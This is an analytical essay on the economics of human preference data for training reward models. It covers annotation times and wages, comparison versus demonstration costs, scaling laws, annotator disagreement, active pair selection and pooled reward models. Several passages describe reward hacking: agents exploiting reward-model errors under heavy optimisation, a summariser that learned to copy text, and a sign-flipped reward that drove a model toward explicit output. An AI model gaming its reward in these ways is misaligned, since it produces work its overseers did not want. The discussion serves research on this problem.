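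The shortest judgements are of things an annotator can see at a glance. The Atari comparisons took about 3.6 seconds each. Judgements of still images are also quick. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 850,000 human preferences between pictures, at nearly $50,000. That is about 6 cents per pair, which would buy 8 to 18 seconds of work at $12 to $25 an hour. The human labels of TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, which would buy 12 to 25 seconds at the same wages.

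For longer texts, the time spent reading sets a minimum cost per judgement. A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so the 304 words in Lee and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a human label take 76 seconds to read. At $31 an hour, the reading alone would cost 65 cents, almost all of the 67 cents they took from Google's price list. The annotators therefore either earned less than $31 an hour or read very fast.

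Two 500-word answers take a little over four minutes to read, so five minutes is a reasonable allowance to compare them if the annotator doesn't need to look anything up. Shorter exchanges take less time. If we assume a wage of $15 an hour, the usual pay in Ganguli and colleagues' project would cover one and a half to two minutes per turn of a four-turn conversation, including writing the next message.

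Judging a video takes a similar amount of time, about two minutes per sample in *ARM*. Annotators take longer when they also write reasons, as the graduate students did for *OSReward*.

Professional documents take much longer to judge. For GDPval, a test set based on 44 occupations, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare finished work by people and by models without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, because the graders had to study the request and any attached files before judging whether, say, a legal brief or a financial model met the client's needs. Annotators of training data may work faster than the graders of a prominent test, but they have to read the same files.

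### Three prices

These times and rates give three very different prices for a comparison. The last column assumes three judges, a 33% supplier margin, and reviewers who accept 90% of the work.

| Comparison | Time and hourly pay | Pay for one judgement | Buyer's price with three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two game clips | 3.6 seconds at $7.25 | 0.7 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Two long chatbot answers | 5 minutes at $31 | $2.58 | $12.85 |
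| Two professional documents | 1 hour at $111 | $111 | $552 |

An expert's judgement of two documents costs about 15,000 times as much as a judgement of two clips, because it takes 1,000 times as long and the hourly pay is 15 times as high. A developer may therefore save more by shortening the expert's task, for instance by asking about one section of a report, than by finding a cheaper expert.

The middle price is the least certain, because "a comparison of two answers" can mean so many different jobs. A one-minute comparison at $12 an hour costs 20 cents in pay, while a ten-minute comparison at $50 an hour costs $8.33. The $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human-labelled pair falls within this range. After a 33% margin, it would pay for 1.7 minutes of one person's time at $31 an hour, which is long enough to choose between two short summaries but not to check a fact.

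Using three judges per pair makes sense when each judgement is cheap and often wrong. When experts cost $111 a judgement, a developer would do better to start with one judge per pair and pay for more only where the first is unsure.

### Writing an example or judging two

In GDPval, professionals took about seven hours on average to produce each piece of work, while comparing two finished pieces took a little over an hour. At $111 an hour, a demonstration costs about $777 and a comparison somewhat more than $111. The demonstration costs up to seven times as much, which fits Hubinger's assumption that feedback is easier to get than demonstrations.

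The cost advantage of comparisons over demonstrations can be larger for ordinary writing. If an annotator writes 20 words a minute, an assumed figure, and reads 240, a 150-word reply takes 7.5 minutes to write, while two such replies take 1.25 minutes to read. Writing also pays more, with Mercor's salary guide listing $12–25 an hour for everyday rating and $25–53 for writing prompts and responses. At the middle of each range, the demonstration costs $4.88 and the comparison 39 cents, a ratio of nearly 13.

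Writing no longer costs more than comparing when the output is short. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Unnatural Instructions* that a person could write 15 examples of an instruction and its correct result in about an hour, or four minutes each. At $31 an hour, each example costs $2.07, which is less than the $2.58 for comparing two long answers. Many of their examples had one-word results, such as whether a statement is true. When a person can give the right answer in one word, there is little reason to have them choose between two machine-written answers instead.

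Developers often ask for more than an answer. Some of the workers whom Dzieza interviewed wrote an ideal response and then explained every step that led to it, in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning. Others wrote a request, an ideal response and a detailed list of criteria. At an assumed $50 an hour, the retail expert would earn $400 for an item at the 8-hour time limit, $250 at the 5-hour limit and $175 at the 3.5-hour limit. With a 33% margin, the client would pay about $600, $370 and $260, all within the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain heard for one training problem.

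Creating background material for tasks adds a further cost. For one kind of project, teams of professionals at Mercor act out the work of an invented company, such as a mining firm considering whether to build data centres, and produce a hundred or more documents. One participant recalled working 16 hours a day for several days on such files, which other workers then used to set problems for a model. This cost belongs to S in the cost equation, since many demonstrations and comparisons can share one set of documents.

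Demonstrations also become harder to buy as models improve, because an example that is no better than the model's own work teaches it little. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years. He told *Fast Company* that he had watched the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. An expert like him can spend days on material that turns out to have no value.

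### When checking takes as long as doing

Comparisons lose their advantage when an annotator can't see which answer is better without doing research. Let v be the minutes needed to find out whether an answer is right, and L its length in words. With the reading and writing speeds above, the times in minutes are

writing = v + L/20

comparing = c·v + 2L/240

The factor c is the number of investigations a comparison requires. It is near 0 when the annotator can see the difference just by reading the answers, as with a clumsy summary of a text they have already read. It is 1 when one investigation is enough to check both answers, and 2 when the answers make different claims that need separate checks.

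If a 150-word answer to a legal question needs 30 minutes of research, writing it takes 37.5 minutes in total. Comparing two such answers takes just over a minute if c is 0, 31 minutes if c is 1, and 61 minutes if c is 2. If c is 2, comparing two answers takes longer than writing one whenever each answer needs more than about six minutes of research.

The formula is only approximate, and annotators can often take shortcuts. If one answer cites a case that doesn't exist, the annotator can reject it without checking the rest. But when both answers are good, the annotator has to check every important claim in each, so comparisons probably become slower as models improve. Medical answers can be hard to check too. Mercor asks its clinicians to judge whether a recommendation follows current standards of care and would work in practice, which even a specialist may have to look up.

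A developer can reduce this cost by using the same research for several judgements. Suppose a lawyer spends 30 minutes finding the right answer to one question, then ranks five replies of 150 words each. Reading them takes about three minutes, and the ranking contains ten pairs. In the same 33 minutes, the lawyer could have researched a new question and made one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from a single ranking overlap, but ranking is still better value unless the ten pairs together improve the reward model barely more than one independent comparison would.

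## How many comparisons one task needs

In research on language models, one team saw almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons, and others collected 60,000 or more judgements to teach a model to summarise. Comparing two long chatbot answers costs $12.85 with three judges and $4.28 with one. With one judge, 2,000 comparisons would cost about $8,600 and 60,000 would cost about $257,000.

### When a reward model is usable

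Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of outputs it has not seen, by counting how often it picks the one that people preferred. A reward model can do well on this test and still be inadequate for training, because an agent in training searches for the outputs that score highest, which are not typical. Suppose an agent can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them all correctly except for one terrible answer, which it puts first. A random pair includes that answer only 0.2% of the time, so the reward model is right on at least 99.8% of pairs. But an agent that looks for the highest score will give the terrible answer every time.

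A reward model is usable only if an agent can optimise the model's score as far as the developer intends and still produce work that people prefer to what it produced before.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before they get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project labelled pairs of answers instead, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The team then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked them with the large one. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising.

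The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the agent writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the resulting behaviour departs from the agent's original behaviour. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Picking from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking from 60,000 gives about 10. If d is the square root of the divergence, then

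gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α measures how quickly the score rises at first, and β measures how much the reward model's errors reduce it later. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the agent picks from about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 when it picks from 60,000. Training on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced this decline, but the team found no simple rule linking α and β to the number of comparisons.

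Testing on unseen pairs can still help a developer choose between reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on unseen pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and however much data they were trained on. But the test doesn't show when to stop optimising. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summarising agent too far, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

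### Five thousand choices for style, sixty thousand for summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue excerpts from books. In one task the continuation had to be positive and happy, and in the other vividly descriptive. Annotators saw four short continuations and chose the best. People preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 choices did no better. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 generally did worse, though 2,500 still worked well for happy continuations.

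Five thousand choices may not have produced the best possible agent. In a separate test with a smaller model, a program made the choices by scoring how positive each text was. Training an agent to perform nearly as well as one with direct access to the score took between 20,000 and 60,000 choices.

The 5,000 also leaves out some of the work the developer has to pay for. The supplier, Scale AI, mixed in test questions with known answers and discarded the work of annotators who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues point out that in a short training run, these extra labels can easily outnumber the ones used.

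Summarising was much harder, and after 60,000 choices the agent had mostly learned to copy. It used whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time when summarising forum posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of posts and 84% of articles, but they slightly preferred a summary that repeated the first three sentences of the text.

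The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of articles from each model. The agent's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles, and the original model's for 6 of each. The researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Training on more judgements did not reliably help. The agent trained on 60,000 judgements beat the one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of forum posts, and beat the one trained on 15,000 for only 47% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues thought the quality of the data limited the agent. If so, buying another 60,000 of the same judgements would have been a waste.

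In their work on summaries the following year, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs by about 1.1 percentage points. At $4.28 per comparison, going from 32,000 to 64,000 would cost about $137,000 and add roughly one point. A developer who stopped at 8,000 instead of 64,000 would save about $240,000 and give up about 3.3 points. That may be worthwhile for a small task, but a few points of accuracy can matter more once an agent is trained against the reward model, because training can exploit the model's mistakes.

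### A minimum of about two thousand

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying numbers of comparisons, up to 90,000. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance on unseen pairs, and optimising against them brought little improvement. Above that number, all of them improved with more data.

The team checked whether the reward models had had too little training. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Larger reward models generally improved faster past the minimum number of comparisons, but their minimum wasn't much lower. This last result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and the researchers warn that it may be a peculiarity of their setup.

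The minimum may also be lower for a narrow task. The prompts in this experiment covered a broad range of instructions, so the reward model had to learn about many kinds of work from 2,000 comparisons. Simulated robots learned simple movements from several hundred. But human labels would raise the minimum, because people contradict each other and themselves, while the model that labeled the data in this experiment always chose the answer with the higher score.

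### Slow gains after that

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the best recent measurement of what additional comparisons are worth. A reward model with 70 billion parameters made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from which reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned. For 128 new prompts, the team let each reward model pick from as many as 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of answers. If M is the number of comparisons, the results followed the curve

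peak gain = a + b√(log M)

For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log M itself did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. The gains diminish quickly on either curve.

How quickly the gains shrink does not depend on the values of a and b. The square root of log M is 2.53 at 600 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000, and it reaches the halfway point, 3.04, at about 10,300. A developer who bought 10,300 comparisons at $4.28 each would spend about $44,000 to get half of the improvement available between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The other half would cost another $1.24 million.

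Aouad and colleagues explain the curve by treating training as a search for the best of many random answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the search can't find anything better than the best of those. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24, so each tenfold increase in answers adds less than the one before.

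The same theory implies a limit on how hard an agent can usefully optimise. That limit, measured in KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the agent can pick from roughly three to ten times as many answers before further search mainly finds errors in the reward model.

The experiment probably understates what a small budget can do. The team always made 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the total by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer with money for 600 comparisons would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts and would probably get a better reward model. Some of the measured improvement must come from more varied prompts. The prompts also ranged over programming, mathematics and many other subjects, and a single task has less variety to cover.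 The team picked or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and did not train an agent by reinforcement learning or test human labels.

### What stronger models have changed

A stronger starting model needs fewer comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the data raised it by 1.1. Doubling the size therefore helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. For a developer who pays several dollars per comparison, a larger model is probably the cheaper way to raise accuracy. Pretraining on related tasks can also help, which may be one reason the robot arm learned to fold shorts from so few comparisons.

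Larger reward models also show diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the same curve fitted their results at all three model sizes, and for the two larger ones it fitted better than any alternative they tried.

Stronger agents also have less to learn from feedback. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, an agent with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, although it exploited the reward model's errors no more than the smaller one did. Training can also make a good agent worse, as it did for Qwen on summaries with fewer than about 6,000 human examples. Stronger agents' answers may also be harder to judge. Annotators can quickly reject a summary that invents facts, but when two summaries are accurate, the choice depends more on taste and annotators are more likely to disagree.

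### What disagreement costs

A simple model shows how many extra comparisons disagreement makes necessary. Assume that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability q. Assume also that annotators make their mistakes independently and are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

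a = q² + (1 − q)²

Multiplying this by two, subtracting one and rearranging gives

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

The quantity 2q − 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. At 80% agreement, q is 0.887, so 1,000 comparisons contain 887 right answers and 113 wrong ones. The difference is 774, compared with 1,000 for perfect annotators.

A reward model learns from small tendencies in the choices, such as a slight preference for shorter answers. Mistakes shrink every such tendency by the factor 2q − 1. Collecting more comparisons makes a tendency easier to distinguish from chance, but random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. To compensate for a tendency that has shrunk to 0.774 of its true size, a developer needs 1/0.774², or about 1.7, times as many comparisons. In general, the number needed rises by a factor of

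1 / (2q − 1)² = 1 / (2a − 1)

| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of each annotator | Increase in comparisons | Needed in place of 5,000 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1.25 times | 6,250 |
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times | 8,300 |
| 73% | 84% | 2.2 times | 10,900 |
| 63% | 75% | 3.8 times | 19,200 |
| 60% | 72% | 5 times | 25,000 |
| 55% | 66% | 10 times | 50,000 |

InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, so their disagreement would roughly double the number of comparisons needed. That number rises steeply as agreement falls toward 50%, the rate two people would reach by guessing. Raising agreement from 63% to 73% with better instructions would save 8,300 comparisons in the example, or about $36,000 at $4.28 each.

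Under the same model, a developer with a fixed budget should ask one person about each of three different pairs, rather than three people about the same pair. When annotators agree 73% of the time, one annotator is right 84% of the time and a majority of three is right 93% of the time. By the formula, the majority's answer is worth 1.6 single comparisons but costs as much as three. Repeated judgements are still useful for finding careless annotators and for building test sets, where each label has to be reliable.

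### When the formula fails

Low agreement can come from differing preferences rather than mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of the annotators on a task prefer brief answers, the rest prefer detailed ones, and all of them judge their own preference correctly. Two annotators chosen at random will agree about 63% of the time. The formula still gives a factor of 3.8, but the extra comparisons only make it more certain what the majority prefers. If detailed answers are right for some users, the developer has to decide which users the agent should serve, or train it to tell them apart.

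The choices alone may not show which explanation is right. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe how a chatbot's users choose between two answers when nobody pays or supervises them. The probability that a user picks the first answer is

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

p is the share of all people who would prefer that answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If users pick the first answer 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and 60% of people prefer it, or everyone may prefer it and the users' attentiveness is only 0.2. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a few dozen careful judgements by its own staff.

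The formula also treats all annotators alike. Suppose half of them are always right and half guess. Two annotators chosen at random then agree 62.5% of the time, so by the formula the developer needs four times as many comparisons as if every annotator were always right. But if the developer can identify the guessers and discard their work, twice as many is enough, because the remaining half are all correct.

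Cai and Li propose a way to identify users who are guessing. Each user chooses between answers from two models, one known to be better. If careful people prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, a user who has picked it in only 50 of 100 cases is probably not paying attention. The method doesn't work for someone who has made only a few choices, and it could misclassify a careful person with unusual tastes as careless.

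High agreement can be misleading too. If annotators all use the same shortcut, such as checking whether a summary copies the text, they will often agree even when they are wrong. The formula would then give a low number of comparisons, when the real problem is the instructions.

Finally, a labeling error does little harm when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels. If those errors had been equally likely on every pair, the formula would require about nine times as many comparisons. But the errors fell mainly on nearly equal pairs, and the peak gain still grew with the square root of log M, although the results followed the curve a little less closely.

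The formula applies only to choices between two outputs. The researchers in the GPT-2 experiments agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four. That is much better than 60% on pairs, because people guessing at random would agree only 25% of the time with four outputs, compared with 50% with two.

### Collecting comparisons during training

A developer can try to get more from each comparison by having annotators judge the agent's latest work instead of its early attempts. Ziegler and colleagues compared this continuing feedback with feedback on early attempts only, using equal numbers of choices. It made no difference on the two style tasks. On summaries, annotators preferred the agent trained with continuing feedback for 65% of news articles and 64% of forum posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts. The experiment doesn't show how many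 fewer choices would have been enough to match the other agent. The researchers caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

Continuous labelling was awkward because collecting choices, training the reward model and training the agent all happened at once, and a bug in any of them could break the whole process. Scale AI also had trouble maintaining quality, because by the time it identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

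Somebody has to supervise the process. In one case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Because the instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the agent learned to write nothing else, and the annotators had no way to stop the training. The team afterwards recommended working in batches: collect choices, train the reward model, train the agent against it, then collect more choices on the agent's new work. This leaves time to check the annotators and lets a developer stop buying choices once a new batch brings little improvement.

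### Choosing informative pairs

Some comparisons teach a reward model almost nothing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Choosing between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." conveys little, while choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which answer people consider correct.

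The Google DeepMind team built a method to find the more useful pairs. For each prompt, the agent writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 extra small networks, each of which predicts how likely one answer is to win in every pair. The method sends the annotator the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, a human choice will resolve the uncertainty. If all 100 predict 50%, the reward model already predicts that people will be divided, and one more choice would add little information.

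The method updates both the reward model and the agent after each batch of 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, an agent with 9 billion parameters did as well as one trained by the ordinary method on 200,000 comparisons collected at the start. At $4.28 per comparison, this would cut the cost from $856,000 to less than $86,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods for choosing informative comparisons had reduced the number needed by a factor of two to five.

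The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, which also includes labelling during training and a small adjustment that stops the agent's performance from collapsing partway through. The team projects that the saving would eventually grow to a thousandfold, with one million choices matching the results of a billion. This projection is a poor basis for a budget because it extends two fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 choices the team tested.

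In place of people, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself trained on human feedback, both made the choices in the experiment and judged the finished agents. The results therefore would not show whether the agents had learned to exploit its mistakes. The training prompts covered many subjects, and each appeared only once. On a narrow task, answers may be more alike, which could leave fewer informative pairs but would also make uninformative ones easier to avoid.

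The method would also be slow with human annotators. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make about 312 rounds, and the agent has to wait for each round to finish. If annotators returned one batch an hour during an eight-hour day, training would take 39 working days. Larger batches would shorten this, but the agent would then learn from older and less carefully chosen pairs.

Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewards the agent for producing answers in areas where past comparisons leave the most uncertainty, and reports that this makes better use of feedback than earlier methods. However, Ye and Benton found no benefit from selection in some of their tests.

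### Showing several outputs at once

Annotators in the GPT-2 experiments saw four outputs at a time so that they could read the prompt once and use it for several judgements. The longest texts for summarising were about 375 words, and the longest summaries about 55. At 240 words a minute, reading a text and summaries of these lengths takes 2.0 minutes with two summaries and 2.5 minutes with four. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, so the annotator could provide up to twice the information in about 23% more time.

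This is an upper limit, because Ziegler and colleagues did not measure the saving. The advantage also disappears when the outputs are long and the prompt is short. Reading four 500-word answers takes twice as long as reading two, which cancels out the extra information. Choosing the best of four leaves the other three unranked. A full ranking orders all four, but it takes more thought, and the pairs it produces overlap.

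### Asking for more than a choice

Feedback richer than a choice can be a score, a comment or a correction. Ziegler and colleagues first asked annotators to rate outputs from 1 to 10, which should convey more information. But good annotators often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the agent improved. Many ratings clustered around 7 and 8, so careless annotators could go unnoticed by giving those numbers. The team switched to choices, which had proved almost as useful as ratings in tests with simulated annotators.

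They later suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two annotators who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are faults, which would make their work easier to check. The team did not try this, but the later experiments with separate criteria for robots and written comments on stories support the idea.

Written comments can reduce the number of judgements a task needs, but they also make each judgement take longer. If an annotator needs 5 minutes to choose between two answers and 20 minutes to choose and write a useful comment, the comments save money only if they cut the number of judgements by more than a factor of four. They are most likely to save money when the annotator already spends a long time studying the work. A lawyer who has spent an hour comparing two contracts can write down the reasons in another ten minutes,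 which raises the cost of the judgement by only a sixth.

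## Whether feedback for one task serves another

A developer who trains a separate reward model for every task pays for a new set of comparisons each time, so a thousand tasks cost a thousand times as much as one. If comparisons from some tasks also help a reward model judge others, the total cost grows much more slowly.

### The break-even number of tasks

Let T be the number of tasks and c the human cost of a reward model for one task alone. Separate reward models cost

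T·c

The alternative is a pooled reward model, which learns from comparisons on many tasks together. The developer pays a fixed cost F for this shared base, then a smaller cost d to adapt it to each task. The total is

F + T·d

Sharing is cheaper when F + T·d is less than T·c. Subtracting T·d from both sides gives F < T(c − d), so the break-even number of tasks is

T = F / (c − d)

Feedback is easiest to count in comparisons. Suppose a separate reward model needs 2,000 comparisons, about the minimum that Gao and colleagues found, while the shared base needs 100,000 and each top-up needs 200. Sharing would then save 1,800 comparisons per task after the base is built, so it would need fewer in total from the 56th task onwards (100,000 / 1,800 ≈ 55.6). It would take 102,000 comparisons instead of 20,000 for 10 tasks, and 300,000 instead of two million for 1,000 tasks.

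| Top-up per task | Tasks needed to break even | Comparisons for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 56 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100,000 |
| 1,800 | 500 | 1,900,000 |
| 2,000 | never | 2,100,000 |

Raising the top-up from 0 to 200 hardly changes the break-even number, but it triples the comparisons needed for 1,000 tasks. As the number of tasks grows from a few dozen to thousands, a developer's main concern shifts from F to d.

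A task's set-up costs may be the same whether or not it shares feedback with other tasks. In that case, sharing doesn't save any of that money, and the set-up costs cancel out of c − d, so they don't change the break-even number.

For Leike and colleagues, whether feedback is affordable depends on how well the reward model generalises. With unlimited data, a developer could store the right reward for every situation in a table. A realistic budget covers only a few situations, so the reward model has to predict the reward in the rest. They were referring to situations an agent meets while doing its work, but the size of d depends on the same ability to generalise, applied across tasks.

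An agent that can do a broad range of useful work may already have learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness. Explaining what people want in terms of those concepts could take much less feedback than teaching the concepts from scratch. But neural networks don't share people's habits of thought, and tiny changes to an input can cause them to make mistakes, so even a large number of labels may not be enough.

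### Pooled reward models for chatbots

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model on requests that they sorted into ten categories. Of the customers' requests, 45.6% were for new text, such as a story or an advert, 4.2% were for summaries, and 1.9% were for extracting information from a text. The rankings for the reward model's 33,207 training prompts make between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and the paper gives the number as roughly ten times the number of prompts.

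Customers wrote 26,584 of those prompts. If these prompts followed the overall distribution, about 1,100 were for summaries and 500 for extraction. Stiennon and colleagues had collected nearly 65,000 comparisons for summaries alone. InstructGPT's reward model probably relied on what it had learned from the common categories to score the rarer ones, but its overall accuracy of 72.4% doesn't show how well it scored them.

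Meta used much more feedback for its chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's own annotators and about 1.5 million from seven public datasets. The paper gives a total of 2,919,326, but the rows of its table add up to 2,920,903. Over a million of the public comparisons came from the StackExchange forums, so the total greatly overstates the amount of paid labelling.

Even with this much data, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but would be unsafe. The company then tested each reward model on both kinds of comparison:

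| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model did almost as well on safety as the safety model, but the safety model was 7 points worse on helpfulness. Both were trained on some data of the other kind. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's training data and improved its accuracy most on pairs where both answers were safe. The helpfulness model seems to have had a larger share of outside data, which may explain part of the difference.

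A shared base also goes out of date as the agent changes, so Meta gathered new comparisons every week while it trained five successive versions of the chatbot. A developer who moves to a stronger agent may have to pay part of F again.

### A base with few human labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a shared base mostly from material that already existed. Their company, Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained its main reward models on 26 million of them. People checked only a small fraction, in a procedure that the team repeated eight times:

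1. Annotators labelled a core set of pairs, using search engines and language models to check facts and code.
2. A reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs, and the team tested it on the human-labelled ones.
3. For every pair that the reward model got wrong, software found up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool.
4. Language models labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples.

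For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, software used agreement between reward models and language models to decide which existing labels to keep.

The annotation took roughly nine months. Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or 78,000 to 117,000 over 39 weeks. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of fully verified pairs as "fewer than 500K", which is true as an upper limit but misleading as an estimate, since 500,000 labels would take three to five years at that pace. Human labels probably covered less than half a percent of the final training data, not the "couple percent" the paper mentions. The lower count also fits the paper's advice to budget for on the order of 100,000 human-checked pairs.

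At the stated prices, the human labels cost between $7,800 and $82,000, not counting the unpaid time of the researchers who helped. The automated labeling and filtering may have cost more. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume 5 cents for each language-model label and 1 cent for each pair in the large-scale filtering. At those prices, labeling a million pairs with a language model and filtering another 39 million would cost $440,000. Adding the human labels would bring F to as much as about $520,000.

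This is little compared with the price of expert feedback. One expert's comparison of two professional documents costs about $184, including the supplier's margin and rejected work, which is a third of the price given earlier for three judges. If a shared base cut the number of these comparisons from 2,000 to 200, it would save $331,200 per task and pay for itself by the second task. Developers who download Skywork's published reward models don't have to pay F.

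But the paper's tests don't show that general feedback can replace so much expert feedback. They cover general chat, safety, mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. On seven such tests, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These scores don't measure how many extra comparisons Skywork's model would need before it could judge a lease review.

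Pooling data alone did not bring this improvement. A reward model the team trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single collection. The difference may be due to chance, but the extra data evidently didn't help much. In another experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

Careful human judgement made a clearer difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had detailed guidance and tools raised it by 3.2. Machine checking without human examples reached 74.2 after eight rounds, compared with 79.0 for the version with human guidance. A small set of human labels can therefore support a large dataset, but only if those labels are good.

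### How small the top-up can be

The best direct measurement of d comes from simulated robots. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on 10 earlier tasks and adapted it to six new ones, such as opening a drawer or unlocking a door. PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, had needed 25,000 comparisons for the drawer. Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth as many comparisons, or 1,250 for the drawer. On five of the six tasks, their robots eventually did as well as robots trained on the true reward. On three tasks, half as many comparisons gave nearly the same result.

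Their method uses meta-learning, which means training a network so that it learns new tasks quickly. For each earlier task i, with comparisons Dᵢ, a program starts from the network's shared weights ψ and takes one trial step of learning. It then measures the remaining error:

L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

L is the penalty for wrong predictions, α is the step size, and ∇L is the slope that determines the step's direction. The program adjusts ψ to minimize the sum of these errors over all 10 tasks. If the ideal value of one weight were 2 for one task and 6 for another, a starting value of 4 would suit neither task but could make both ideal values easy to reach.

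When comparisons on a new task arrive, the reward model goes back to these starting weights and relearns from all the comparisons collected on that task so far. Without this reset, the robots did worse, though generally still better than with PEBBLE.

A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons in that test. Hejna and Sadigh also tried four simpler tasks with human judges, and thought it reasonable to ask them for about a hundred answers or fewer. The judges often couldn't see any difference between the clips in the pairs that should have been most informative, so the researchers let them skip pairs and showed them more random ones. With human feedback, a robot learned to close a window using the adapted reward model but not using PEBBLE.

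If a developer needs reward models for the first 10 tasks anyway, the comparisons collected for those tasks can serve as the shared base at no extra labelling cost. F is then close to zero, and the saving starts with the eleventh task.

Torne and colleagues used a few hundred pairs per task to adapt an existing reward model to a physical robot arm. This also suggests that adapting a reward model takes little additional feedback, though their demonstrations required further human effort.

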